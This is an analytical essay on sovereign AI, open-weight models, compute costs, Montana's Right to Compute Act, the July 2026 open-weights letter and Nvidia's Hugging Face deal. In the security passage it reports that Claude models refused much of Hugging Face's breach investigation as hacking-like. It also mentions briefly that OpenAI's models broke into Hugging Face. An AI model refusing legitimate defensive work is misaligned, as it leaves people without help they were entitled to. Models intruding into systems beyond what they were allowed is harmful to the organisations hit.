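These forms of dependence differ in how quickly a country can lose access. A company can withdraw an online service within hours, as Anthropic did. A downloaded model keeps working, although its developer might not release the next version. Installed chips also keep working unless someone disables them remotely, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches. A country that depends on foreign chips but has its own copy of a model therefore has time to find alternatives.

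Switching suppliers can also change which foreign country a project depends on. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* suggests that telephone companies might train their own versions of DeepSeek or Kimi and sell them to local businesses. Beijing could not recall those copies, but its proposed export controls could make later models harder to get. Users would also inherit any biases or hidden weaknesses in the original models. In a House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, warned against relying on Chinese models and proposed a British one, which he thought would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

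That price is plausible for a modest model. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $7 million. That figure leaves out staff, failed experiments and the cost of serving users, and DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024. A British team with the same budget would have a useful reserve model, but it would not rival Fable 5.

### One gigafactory and OpenAI's fleet

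One of the EU's planned gigafactories would have 100,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the gigafactory would have the compute of 250,000 H100s. That is about 14% of Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, which was 1,743,000 H100-equivalents. Across Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI, the share runs from 11% to 20%.

The comparison also favours the gigafactory, because Europe has yet to build it, whereas OpenAI already had its fleet. OpenAI's reported power capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If its compute tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach 1,743,000 × 3² = 15.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A gigafactory that opened then would have 1.6% as much compute. It would probably use newer chips, but even if they were four times as powerful, it would have only about 6% as much.

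In two weeks, a gigafactory could still supply the 83 million H100-hours needed to train the larger of Alder's two models. Developers also need compute for the many experiments that come before a final training run, and OpenAI's extra capacity helps most with those.

Serving the public is easier than matching OpenAI's research. If half of OpenAI's fleet served a billion people, in line with the even split in its cloud bill, each H100-equivalent served about 1,150. At that rate, a gigafactory could serve about 290 million people, nearly two-thirds of the EU's population. The number would fall if people used agents that need more compute or if the gigafactory spent much of its time training models. Still, the estimate suggests that Europe could run a basic public service on a fraction of OpenAI's compute.

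Whether national control reduces dependence depends on who gets to use the data centres. The French AI and Digital Council warns that new data centres in France won't solve the problem of dependence if most of their capacity goes to American technology companies. A gigafactory that rented 80% of its chips to OpenAI would leave Europe with 50,000 H100-equivalents for its own projects, about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

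### From foreign companies to domestic ones

National control can also concentrate power at home. Suppose a ministry buys AI from three American companies and then adopts a rule that its suppliers must be domestic. If only one domestic company can do the work, the ministry goes from three suppliers to one. The US government then has less power over the ministry, but the sole supplier can raise prices or neglect the service with little fear of losing the contract.

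Europe has few candidates for such contracts. According to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, Mistral reached $400 million in annualised revenue in January 2026, and Canada's Cohere, which has opened an office in Paris, reached $240 million. Germany's Aleph Alpha fell behind and moved from building general-purpose models to consulting. After the June ban, French politicians called for faster support for Mistral and for public contracts that favoured sovereign suppliers, according to a Le Monde report cited in New Space Economy's *Why does the Anthropic restriction make sovereign AI harder to ignore* (2026). These measures would help create a European competitor to the American laboratories, but might also leave governments dependent on a company they could not let fail.

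Companies that stand to gain from sovereignty are among its loudest advocates. Cohere's chief executive wrote that G7 leaders faced a choice between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom" (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*). The ban made his warning somewhat more credible. But he sells one of the alternatives, and a customer locked into Cohere would still depend on a supplier, in this case a Canadian one.

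In other countries, the state itself gains most of the power. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs the Emirati AI company G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. Emirati control over AI would do little to protect a citizen worried about surveillance, because the official responsible for security would also oversee the company running the AI.

Through the June ban, the US government similarly gained influence over who could use Anthropic's models and received a share of the company's compute for testing, but the ban did not spread ownership of the industry. Amazon remained an investor in Anthropic and continued to rent it data-centre capacity. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos had government approval.

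Governments could reduce this problem by splitting contracts between at least two suppliers, or by requiring publicly funded laboratories to release their weights so that other companies could offer the same model. The French AI and Digital Council favours European suppliers and also recommends European rules on portability and interoperability, which would let a ministry leave a domestic champion as easily as an American supplier. However, splitting a small market between several suppliers may leave none of them large enough to train a competitive model.

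### What partial independence buys

Supporters can accept most of this and still think sovereign AI is worth paying for. A hospital needs to keep working if an American service becomes unavailable, but it doesn't need a national copy of OpenAI to do that.

Suppose a health service gets £100 million of value a year from the best foreign model and would get £80 million from a domestic one. A year-long ban on access to the foreign model would cost it £100 million without a domestic backup and £20 million with one. If such a ban had a 5% chance of happening in any year, the backup would save an expected £4 million a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that annually. Many organisations could share one backup, which makes the case much stronger for a whole country than for a single hospital.

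The June ban did less damage than this example implies. It left Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and many other models available, so most customers could switch to something nearly as good. A domestic model would have helped them little. It would help far more if Washington cut off every American model at once, which is less likely but would be much more harmful.

A backup also weakens threats. A government that would lose £20 million has less reason to make concessions than one that would lose £100 million, so a foreign state has less to gain by threatening it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption, so every customer who prepares to leave also increases what the United States would lose by imposing a ban.

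Britain is trying to build a different kind of bargaining power. A minister told the House of Lords in June that sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain" by making technologies that other countries can't do without. The government is spending £1.6 billion on this, with £500 million going into British AI firms and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan that includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. This is cheaper than copying the whole American industry, but it only works if foreigners come to need the products, so a start-up that sells mainly to the British government gives Britain no leverage over the United States.

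There is little evidence that allied pressure ended the June ban. Anthropic credits its new filter and its talks with American agencies, and the first organisations to regain Mythos were all American. Lutnick described the result as the product of two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire. Allies might have more influence over a longer ban because they would have time to move their spending elsewhere.

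The benefit of a backup is easier to get, if someone maintains it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call Fable 5, including those that automatically switch to the newest model, and to test any replacement against their own data and validation rules. If a hospital starts this work on the day of a ban, its AI tools may be offline for weeks, even if the government has a suitable model ready.

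## What do supporters of open weights propose, and how libertarian is it?

Supporters of open weights want everyone to be able to have their own copy of a model, so that a hospital, for example, could keep using one through an export ban. Their arguments draw heavily on libertarian writers, but libertarians are only part of the coalition, and companies and governments with other aims provide much of the money behind open models.

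### Permission, possession and misuse

Libertarians start by asking who should bear the burden of proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports "permissionless innovation", which means people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm (Technology Liberation Front, *Permissionless Innovation*, 2016). Under the opposing "precautionary principle", inventors must first show that they will do no harm. Thierer argues in his book of the same name that precaution leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth (Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*).

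For AI, this means punishing misuse rather than possession. Alder, the hypothetical developer, could publish its weights without a licence, and the police could still arrest anyone who used them for fraud. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) recommends this kind of enforcement for open and closed models alike. It adds that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the US government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. American courts have treated some source code as speech, but weights qualify less clearly because no person can read them.

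Libertarians also expect that if many people have a technology, they will keep each other and the state in check. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that open-source AI should spread freely and face no regulatory barriers. His firm, a16z, makes a similar case in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which presents openness as a way to combat market concentration.

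Neither writer wants government to stay out entirely. Andreessen's essay also called for government and industry to work together to make American AI dominant over China's. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) rejected "industrial policy gimmicks" and said "we won't beat China by copying China". But he also asked Congress to override or pause almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals, which would use federal power to limit state power.

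Libertarians often add that bans on open models would stop only the law-abiding. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, two security firms got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares the libertarian argument to the claim that gun control disarms only the innocent, and replies that a ban can work without being perfect. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a rented server, and a government can regulate both. A ban could therefore make dangerous models harder to get, but the reply doesn't show that the benefit would outweigh the loss to lawful users.

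### Montana's right to compute

Montana has turned part of this argument into law. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, and James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls it the first such law in the world. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include chips, software and machine learning.

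If a Montana city banned residents from running models with more than 100 billion weights, it would have to show that the ban served a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve the same end. A rule against using the same models to defraud people would be much easier to defend, because the Act lists preventing fraud as a compelling interest. It also lists protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centres.

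The Act creates one new duty, which applies when critical infrastructure is controlled by an AI system that makes or strongly influences important decisions. After deploying the system, its operator must write a reasonable risk management policy, considering a recognised standard such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill originally also required a way to shut such systems down, as the description in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still indicates. An earlier Montana Legislature draft allowed restrictions only for public health or safety, but legislators removed that limit, which made the final Act less libertarian in that respect.

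The Act has no effect on federal law, so the federal government could still ban a model in Montana. It also protects people only against government, so a cloud company can refuse a customer, and nobody has to provide a computer to someone who can't afford one.

### Can a dissident run her own agent?

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports activists in authoritarian countries, makes a more practical argument. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who must plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own machine, she does not need the company's permission or have to trust it to keep her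 requests private.

In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, Gladstein (2026) mainly has personal agents in mind, which remember their user's preferences and carry out long tasks. He describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026. It can work with almost any model, so an activist's privacy depends on which model she connects to it. He concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the agents activists need.

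Memory is the first obstacle. GLM 5.2's 744 billion weights take up 372 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. theCUBE Research's *Apple Takes a Bite at AI Sovereignty* (2026) values four of the 512-gigabyte machines at roughly $70,000 in total.

| Mac Studio memory | Price | Largest model at half a byte per weight |
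|---|---|---|
| 96 GB | $5,499 | 192 billion weights |
| 256 GB | $9,499 | 512 billion weights |
| 512 GB | About $17,500 (estimate) | About 1 trillion weights |

These limits leave no room for the agent's working memory. Only the largest machine could hold GLM 5.2, and that machine's estimated price is more than a year's economic output per person in any of Gladstein's three countries. In April, MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Chip Coming to Mac Studio in 2026* reported that high-memory Macs were taking up to four or five months to arrive because companies building AI servers were buying so many memory chips.

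Speed is less of a problem for one person. A computer must read the weights it uses from memory for every token it produces. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. The new Mac Studio can read 1,200 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 1,200 ÷ 18.5, or about 65, tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

A local machine works less well when several people share it. A data centre can read the weights once and use them to answer many people's requests, which makes each answer cheaper. theCUBE Research cites a test in which an older Mac Studio produced 84 tokens a second for one user but only 25 each for eight, or about 200 in total. It estimates that a single H100, a data-centre chip, can produce 1,850–2,780 tokens a second in total when serving many users, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

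Cheaper options exist. Gladstein reported in June that a dozen people were using a model run on about $4,500 of equipment and found it very useful for research. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) recommends Maple AI, a $20-a-month service that runs open models inside secure hardware designed to stop even the provider from reading conversations. The price of the $9,499 Mac would cover nearly 40 years of the service. But a government could block the service or force it to close, so the dissident would have privacy but still depend on the provider.

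Running a model at home doesn't make an agent safe either. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* warns that "agents are not privacy tools" and tells activists not to give them sensitive information, private files or passwords. Gladstein's dissident would be going against that advice if she gave her agent the protest plan. His argument is strongest for private research, translation and drafting, which smaller local models can already do reasonably well.

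### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. In Nvidia's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations argued against restrictions. Washington decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the government's actual complaints concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Prosecuting the fraud and smuggling would fit the libertarian principle of punishing misconduct.

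The signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a model without training one. Mozilla's figures support this. In September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index and was available at 60% of the price. The best model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the top. However, developers were less likely to get open models than closed ones into working products, and 27% of those surveyed named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge.

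There is good evidence that open weights increase competition among models. Business Standard (2026), citing Mozilla's research, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models sharply reduced prices within a few months in 2024, and that the wider market had to respond. The signatories also expect more rivalry among cloud and chip companies, but cheaper models don't guarantee that.

Third, supporters claim that open weights give customers control, because they can adapt a model, keep their data and avoid dependence on one provider. The June ban on Anthropic's models showed why this matters. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met the standard definition of open-source AI's requirement for information about training data. Customers can't rebuild such a model, so they still depend on its developer for the next version.

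On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to help investigate. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the Claude models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so Hugging Face used a version of GLM 5.2 instead. The case shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that they do. The signatories accept that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse.

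They also ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions. Only the last request is clearly libertarian. If taxpayers paid for the compute and datasets, the government would have to decide who received them, much as it does under the industrial policy that Thierer rejects. Nvidia would gain from such a programme because publicly funded researchers would need chips.

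### Who signed

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the first weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic, Apple, Oracle or any Chinese laboratory.

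Four of the five hyperscalers signed a letter warning against leaving advanced AI in a few hands. The letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model, so signing it required little of them.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signatories acted mainly on principle. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and open-model users could replace customers such as OpenAI that are designing their own chips. Replit, which builds software on other companies' models, would like cheaper ones. OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer. These motives suggest that some signatories would change their minds if their business changed, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

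### Four groups with different aims

Public-interest technologists want people to be able to study AI and shape it to their needs. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a way to increase people's agency over AI. Many of these technologists want more than open weights, as the title of Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* indicates. Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A strict libertarian could welcome the release but not the public funding.

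Chinese laboratories want foreign customers despite their shortage of chips, and they have some state backing. Thierer testified that cheap Chinese models are part of an effort to gain market share and spread Beijing's influence. It is odd for libertarians to rely on these laboratories, but Mozilla reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open models built in China.

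| Group | Main reason to support open release | What it wants from government | What could weaken its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | Freedom from prior permission | Punishment of misuse, and little else | Severe harm that punishment can't deter |
| Public-interest technologists | Scrutiny and local control | Public funding and open data | Releases too limited to study or rebuild |
| Chip and cloud sellers | More demand for their products | No bans, and help for buyers of compute | Models that need much less of their hardware |
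| Chinese laboratories | Foreign users and influence | Support from Beijing | Export controls, or a lead worth keeping |

All four groups could oppose a ban on open models and still disagree about almost everything else. For example, every group except the libertarians would probably support a public computing fund.

### Entry and state power

Supporters of open weights assume that new companies can enter the market once weights are free. This is true of companies that host or adapt models, which need only enough hardware to serve their customers. Entry is much harder for companies that want to train a competing model, since the compute for the larger of Alder's two models cost $210 million.

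The libertarian version also assumes that the state is more dangerous than private companies. Gladstein's dissident has good reason to agree, since her main fear about companies is that governments can obtain their records. But a job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects has more to fear from a company. The dissident's own government can also download open weights, and the developer could not cut off a police ministry that used them for surveillance. Open release helps her only if it helps activists more than it helps the police, who can usually afford better hardware.

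### Who pays for the next model?

The programme's supporters also assume that someone will keep paying to train models and then give them away. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. On those figures, open models earn about a twelfth as much per unit of use as closed models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts open models' share of use at 20%, which would make the ratio about a sixth.

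Suppose Alder spends $210 million on training, releases the weights, and earns 20 cents of profit on every million tokens it serves. It would have to serve about a quadrillion tokens to recover the training cost. A rival host could download the same model, charge 10 cents less per million tokens and still make money, because it did not pay for training.

Developers can instead sell customised models, hosting and business agents, according to Brookings, which cites Linux and Android as open systems that supported profitable products. Brookings acknowledges that open-weight companies receive far less investment than OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, so very low prices may not have been sustainable.

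Meta once seemed to have solved the problem. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away. It also hoped to avoid depending on a rival's platform, as it had depended on Apple's.

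A year later, after Llama 4's disappointing launch, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions. Three months later, Meta was one of the letter's original signatories.

Safety may explain part of the change, but Meta's commercial incentives had also shifted. Its spending on AI had risen steeply, and a model that powers Meta's own assistants is more valuable if competitors can't copy it. Companies that expected Meta to keep supplying open models at the frontier had to find another supplier.

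Companies can also return to open weights, as Mozilla reports a major American laboratory did in the summer of 2026. Nvidia has a reason to fund open models as long as they help it sell chips. But that support may depend on a few people. Gladstein recalls that industry insiders feared it would end when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, before he returned. A government could guarantee a supply of open models by paying for them itself, as Switzerland has done, but taxpayers would then be funding a programme that libertarians value partly for its independence from the state.

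## Do open weights spread power or shift it to the owners of chips and clouds?

Even if someone keeps funding open models, users need chips to run them. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West build on this point in the best-known critique of open AI, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They examine five inputs to AI: models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. A developer that publishes its weights shares only the model. It can withhold the training data and the labels workers added to it, and a few companies still own most of the compute.

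The three accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on models, but find that openness alone doesn't make power less concentrated. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), an earlier version, adds that large companies can benefit from openness. When outsiders build on a company's tools, it gets free improvements and a say in the standards everyone else follows.

Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) agrees that openness isn't enough, but argues that any alternative to the large companies must still be open and supported by public computing power. Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) is a little more hopeful. Foster thinks that companies open their models to win markets, but that their competition may spread skills and technology to other firms anyway.

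### How the critique has held up

Events since 2024 support the critique on data. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026, without its training data, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the model's data sources, collection methods and labelling as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore also cannot tell how much human labour went into it.

The claim about compute needs more qualification, because a laboratory can evidently build a competitive model without compute on a hyperscaler's scale. Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but Outlook Business reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Moonshot's K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to the critique, dominant companies would also use openness to entrench themselves, but Moonshot used it to challenge them.

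The evidence on software is mixed. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, supported K3 on both Nvidia and AMD chips on the day the weights came out. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot released some of the code, an outside contributor made it faster on Nvidia's H100, and vLLM's developers built on the result within a day. No single company controls that process. But some of the fastest routines work only on Nvidia's recent chips, while other hardware uses more general code. The volunteers' improvements make Nvidia's chips more attractive, which is broadly consistent with the critique.

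### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits each, they would fill 35. Neither count includes working memory.

The released weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and fill 20 H100s. The model card gives the release format as MXFP4, a 4-bit format, but the download is larger than 4 bits per weight would require. MXFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest comes from several parts of the model, including the attention layers, that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists as kept at higher precision.

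In practice, K3 needs more. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. vLLM's developers recommend a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, though they say it "can barely fit". For a large service, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

Exxact sells an eight-chip B300 server from $456,236, and Ace Computers' *Powerworks Matrix B300 Server* page lists one from $727,569. DataPacket rents one from $40,228 a month, according to its *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* listing. At that rate, the rent would exceed the lower purchase price after about 11 months and the higher one after about 18, not counting the owner's electricity and staff costs. Short rentals can cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late-November price of $10.85 per chip-hour, or about $63,000 a month for eight chips.

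| Way to use a model | Approximate cost | Who could cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| K3 through Moonshot's service | $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens | Moonshot, or a government that can give it orders |
| K3 on a rented B300 server | From $40,000 a month | The cloud company, or a government that can give it orders |
| K3 on an owned B300 server | $456,000–728,000, plus electricity and staff | Nobody, until the hardware needs replacing |
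| K3 on four linked Mac Studios | $70,000 | Nobody, until the hardware needs replacing |
| A small model on a laptop | The price of the laptop | Nobody |

The Mac Studios are the cheapest way to own enough memory for K3. Four of the 512-gigabyte machines are enough, with 2,048 gigabytes in total, but three would fall just short. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, which take up at least 52 gigabytes. If each Mac handled a quarter of the model's layers in turn, reading 1,200 gigabytes a second, the group could produce at most 23 tokens a second, which might be fast enough for one researcher willing to wait but not for a hospital.

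Paying per token would be far cheaper for most people. A small law firm that used 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a month would pay Moonshot $90. Renting a server would save money only if about 450 such firms shared it, and the server would have to keep up when many of them were busy at once.

A laptop can run a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. K3 has 350 times as many weights and is much better at long or difficult tasks. Open weights therefore offer real independence to a hospital or university that can afford a server. An individual has to accept a weaker model or pay someone else to run a strong one.

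### Who earns money from an open model

Anyone with enough chips can technically host K3, so hosts should compete to offer it cheaply. Willison found seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of release, but most charged the same as Moonshot. By late August there were at least ten, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. The article calls the similar prices surprising, because the hosts have different costs, but says there is no proof that Moonshot set them.

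K3's licence may be one reason. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Almost all cloud platforms that resell models probably exceed this limit, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter. Customers who run K3 only for themselves don't need an agreement.

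In early-stage talks in August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). At K3's list price, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 per million output tokens and leave the cloud company $10.50.

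This would help solve the problem of hosts profiting from a model without contributing to its training. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to developers, so developers must expect to gain later. Moonshot has found a way to do so, but only by making its model less open.

The cloud companies would still keep most of the revenue. They can also earn money from K3 without a deal, because smaller hosts rent their machines. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one host serves the model without a partnership with Moonshot, partly on Amazon's cloud. But hosts such as DigitalOcean use their own chips, so some of the income goes to companies other than the hyperscalers. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, predicts that closed laboratories will remain an oligopoly while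 income from open models spreads across many firms.

### Prices and usage

A 2025 working paper by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which used data from OpenRouter, found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models still had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, ITPro reports.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever they offer better value. The estimate relies on benchmarks, which may miss differences in reliability, support and legal protection that customers would pay for. A large shift in demand could also raise the price of running open models while chips are scarce. Nagle presented the research in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) on the website of the Linux Foundation, which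 promotes open-source software and so has an interest in the result.

Open models have since become much more popular on OpenRouter. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. He acknowledges that OpenRouter isn't the whole market. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that run models on their own servers.

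Large companies have moved less towards open models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate that three providers handle 88% of American businesses' use of models through APIs. Neither source is neutral, since the article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The figure is compatible with Tunguz's because the two describe different customers.

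Cheaper models can also increase what customers spend on chips. Suppose a bank pays $100 for some AI work, with $50 covering the computing and $50 going to the model's developer. If an open model cuts the developer's share to $25, the bank can buy a third more work for the same $100, and its spending on computing rises from $50 to about $67. If it instead buys the same amount of work, it saves $25 and the chip owners gain nothing.

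Chip owners have recently been in a strong position. The spot price of renting an Nvidia B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Demand for closed models also contributed, so open weights can explain only part of the increase.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia would like many more customers like that bank. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, provide about 70% of its revenue, according to an estimate by portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia wants more competition among models and clouds, so that their prices fall and more of the value goes to chips.

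On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, almost three times the platform's 2023 valuation. Nvidia already had a minority stake. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia's Jensen Huang over the summer because he thought open-source AI needed more resources. Hugging Face also rents out computing power, so the deal would take Nvidia further into the cloud business.

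Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting different clouds and brands of chip. He wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face."

That promise rules out the most obvious abuse, but Nvidia could favour its own products without requiring anyone to use them. Huang made no commitment about search rankings, recommended hardware or default settings. K3's page in Dell's section of Hugging Face lists one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300, even though vLLM also supports the model on AMD's MI355X. The listing shows how a page could steer a buyer who doesn't look further, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

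Huang also set no limits on Nvidia's use of Hugging Face's data. The analyst Naveen Chhabra told Axios that Nvidia would learn which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the rest of the industry. That would help it design chips and choose investments. The announcement included no end date for the promise, no independent monitor and no penalty for breaking it.

The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal to buy Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 28 October that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" or use the platform to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department, which declined to comment on Hugging Face, is also investigating Nvidia's other deals and how the company sells chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the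 first half of 2027.

Nvidia has some reason to keep its word, because developers use Hugging Face for its compatibility with everyone's products and could leave if that changed. Copying a model's files to another site is easy, and K3's page links to ModelScope, a Chinese alternative. Moving the millions of users, discussions and software tools that rely on Hugging Face would be harder. If the Justice Department is worried, it could seek to make Huang's promises legally binding and add rules on rankings and data.

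### Training on many owners' machines

Some developers hope to avoid large data centres by training models over the internet on machines with many owners. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Newer methods let each participant train a separate copy of the model for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes. If participants sent 1% as much data once every 30 steps, each exchange would take about 12 seconds.

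One of the largest such runs produced Covenant-72B in early 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The larger of Alder's two models needed 250 times as many operations as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or around 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B.

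The gap may narrow. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. But the decentralised runs started very small, and their growth will probably slow as they need more expensive hardware.

Ordinary home computers are of little use for this kind of training, which usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. A full copy of a 72-billion-weight model needs about 1.2 terabytes, so each participant needs something like an eight-chip server. Alder's trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes, or seven linked B300 servers.

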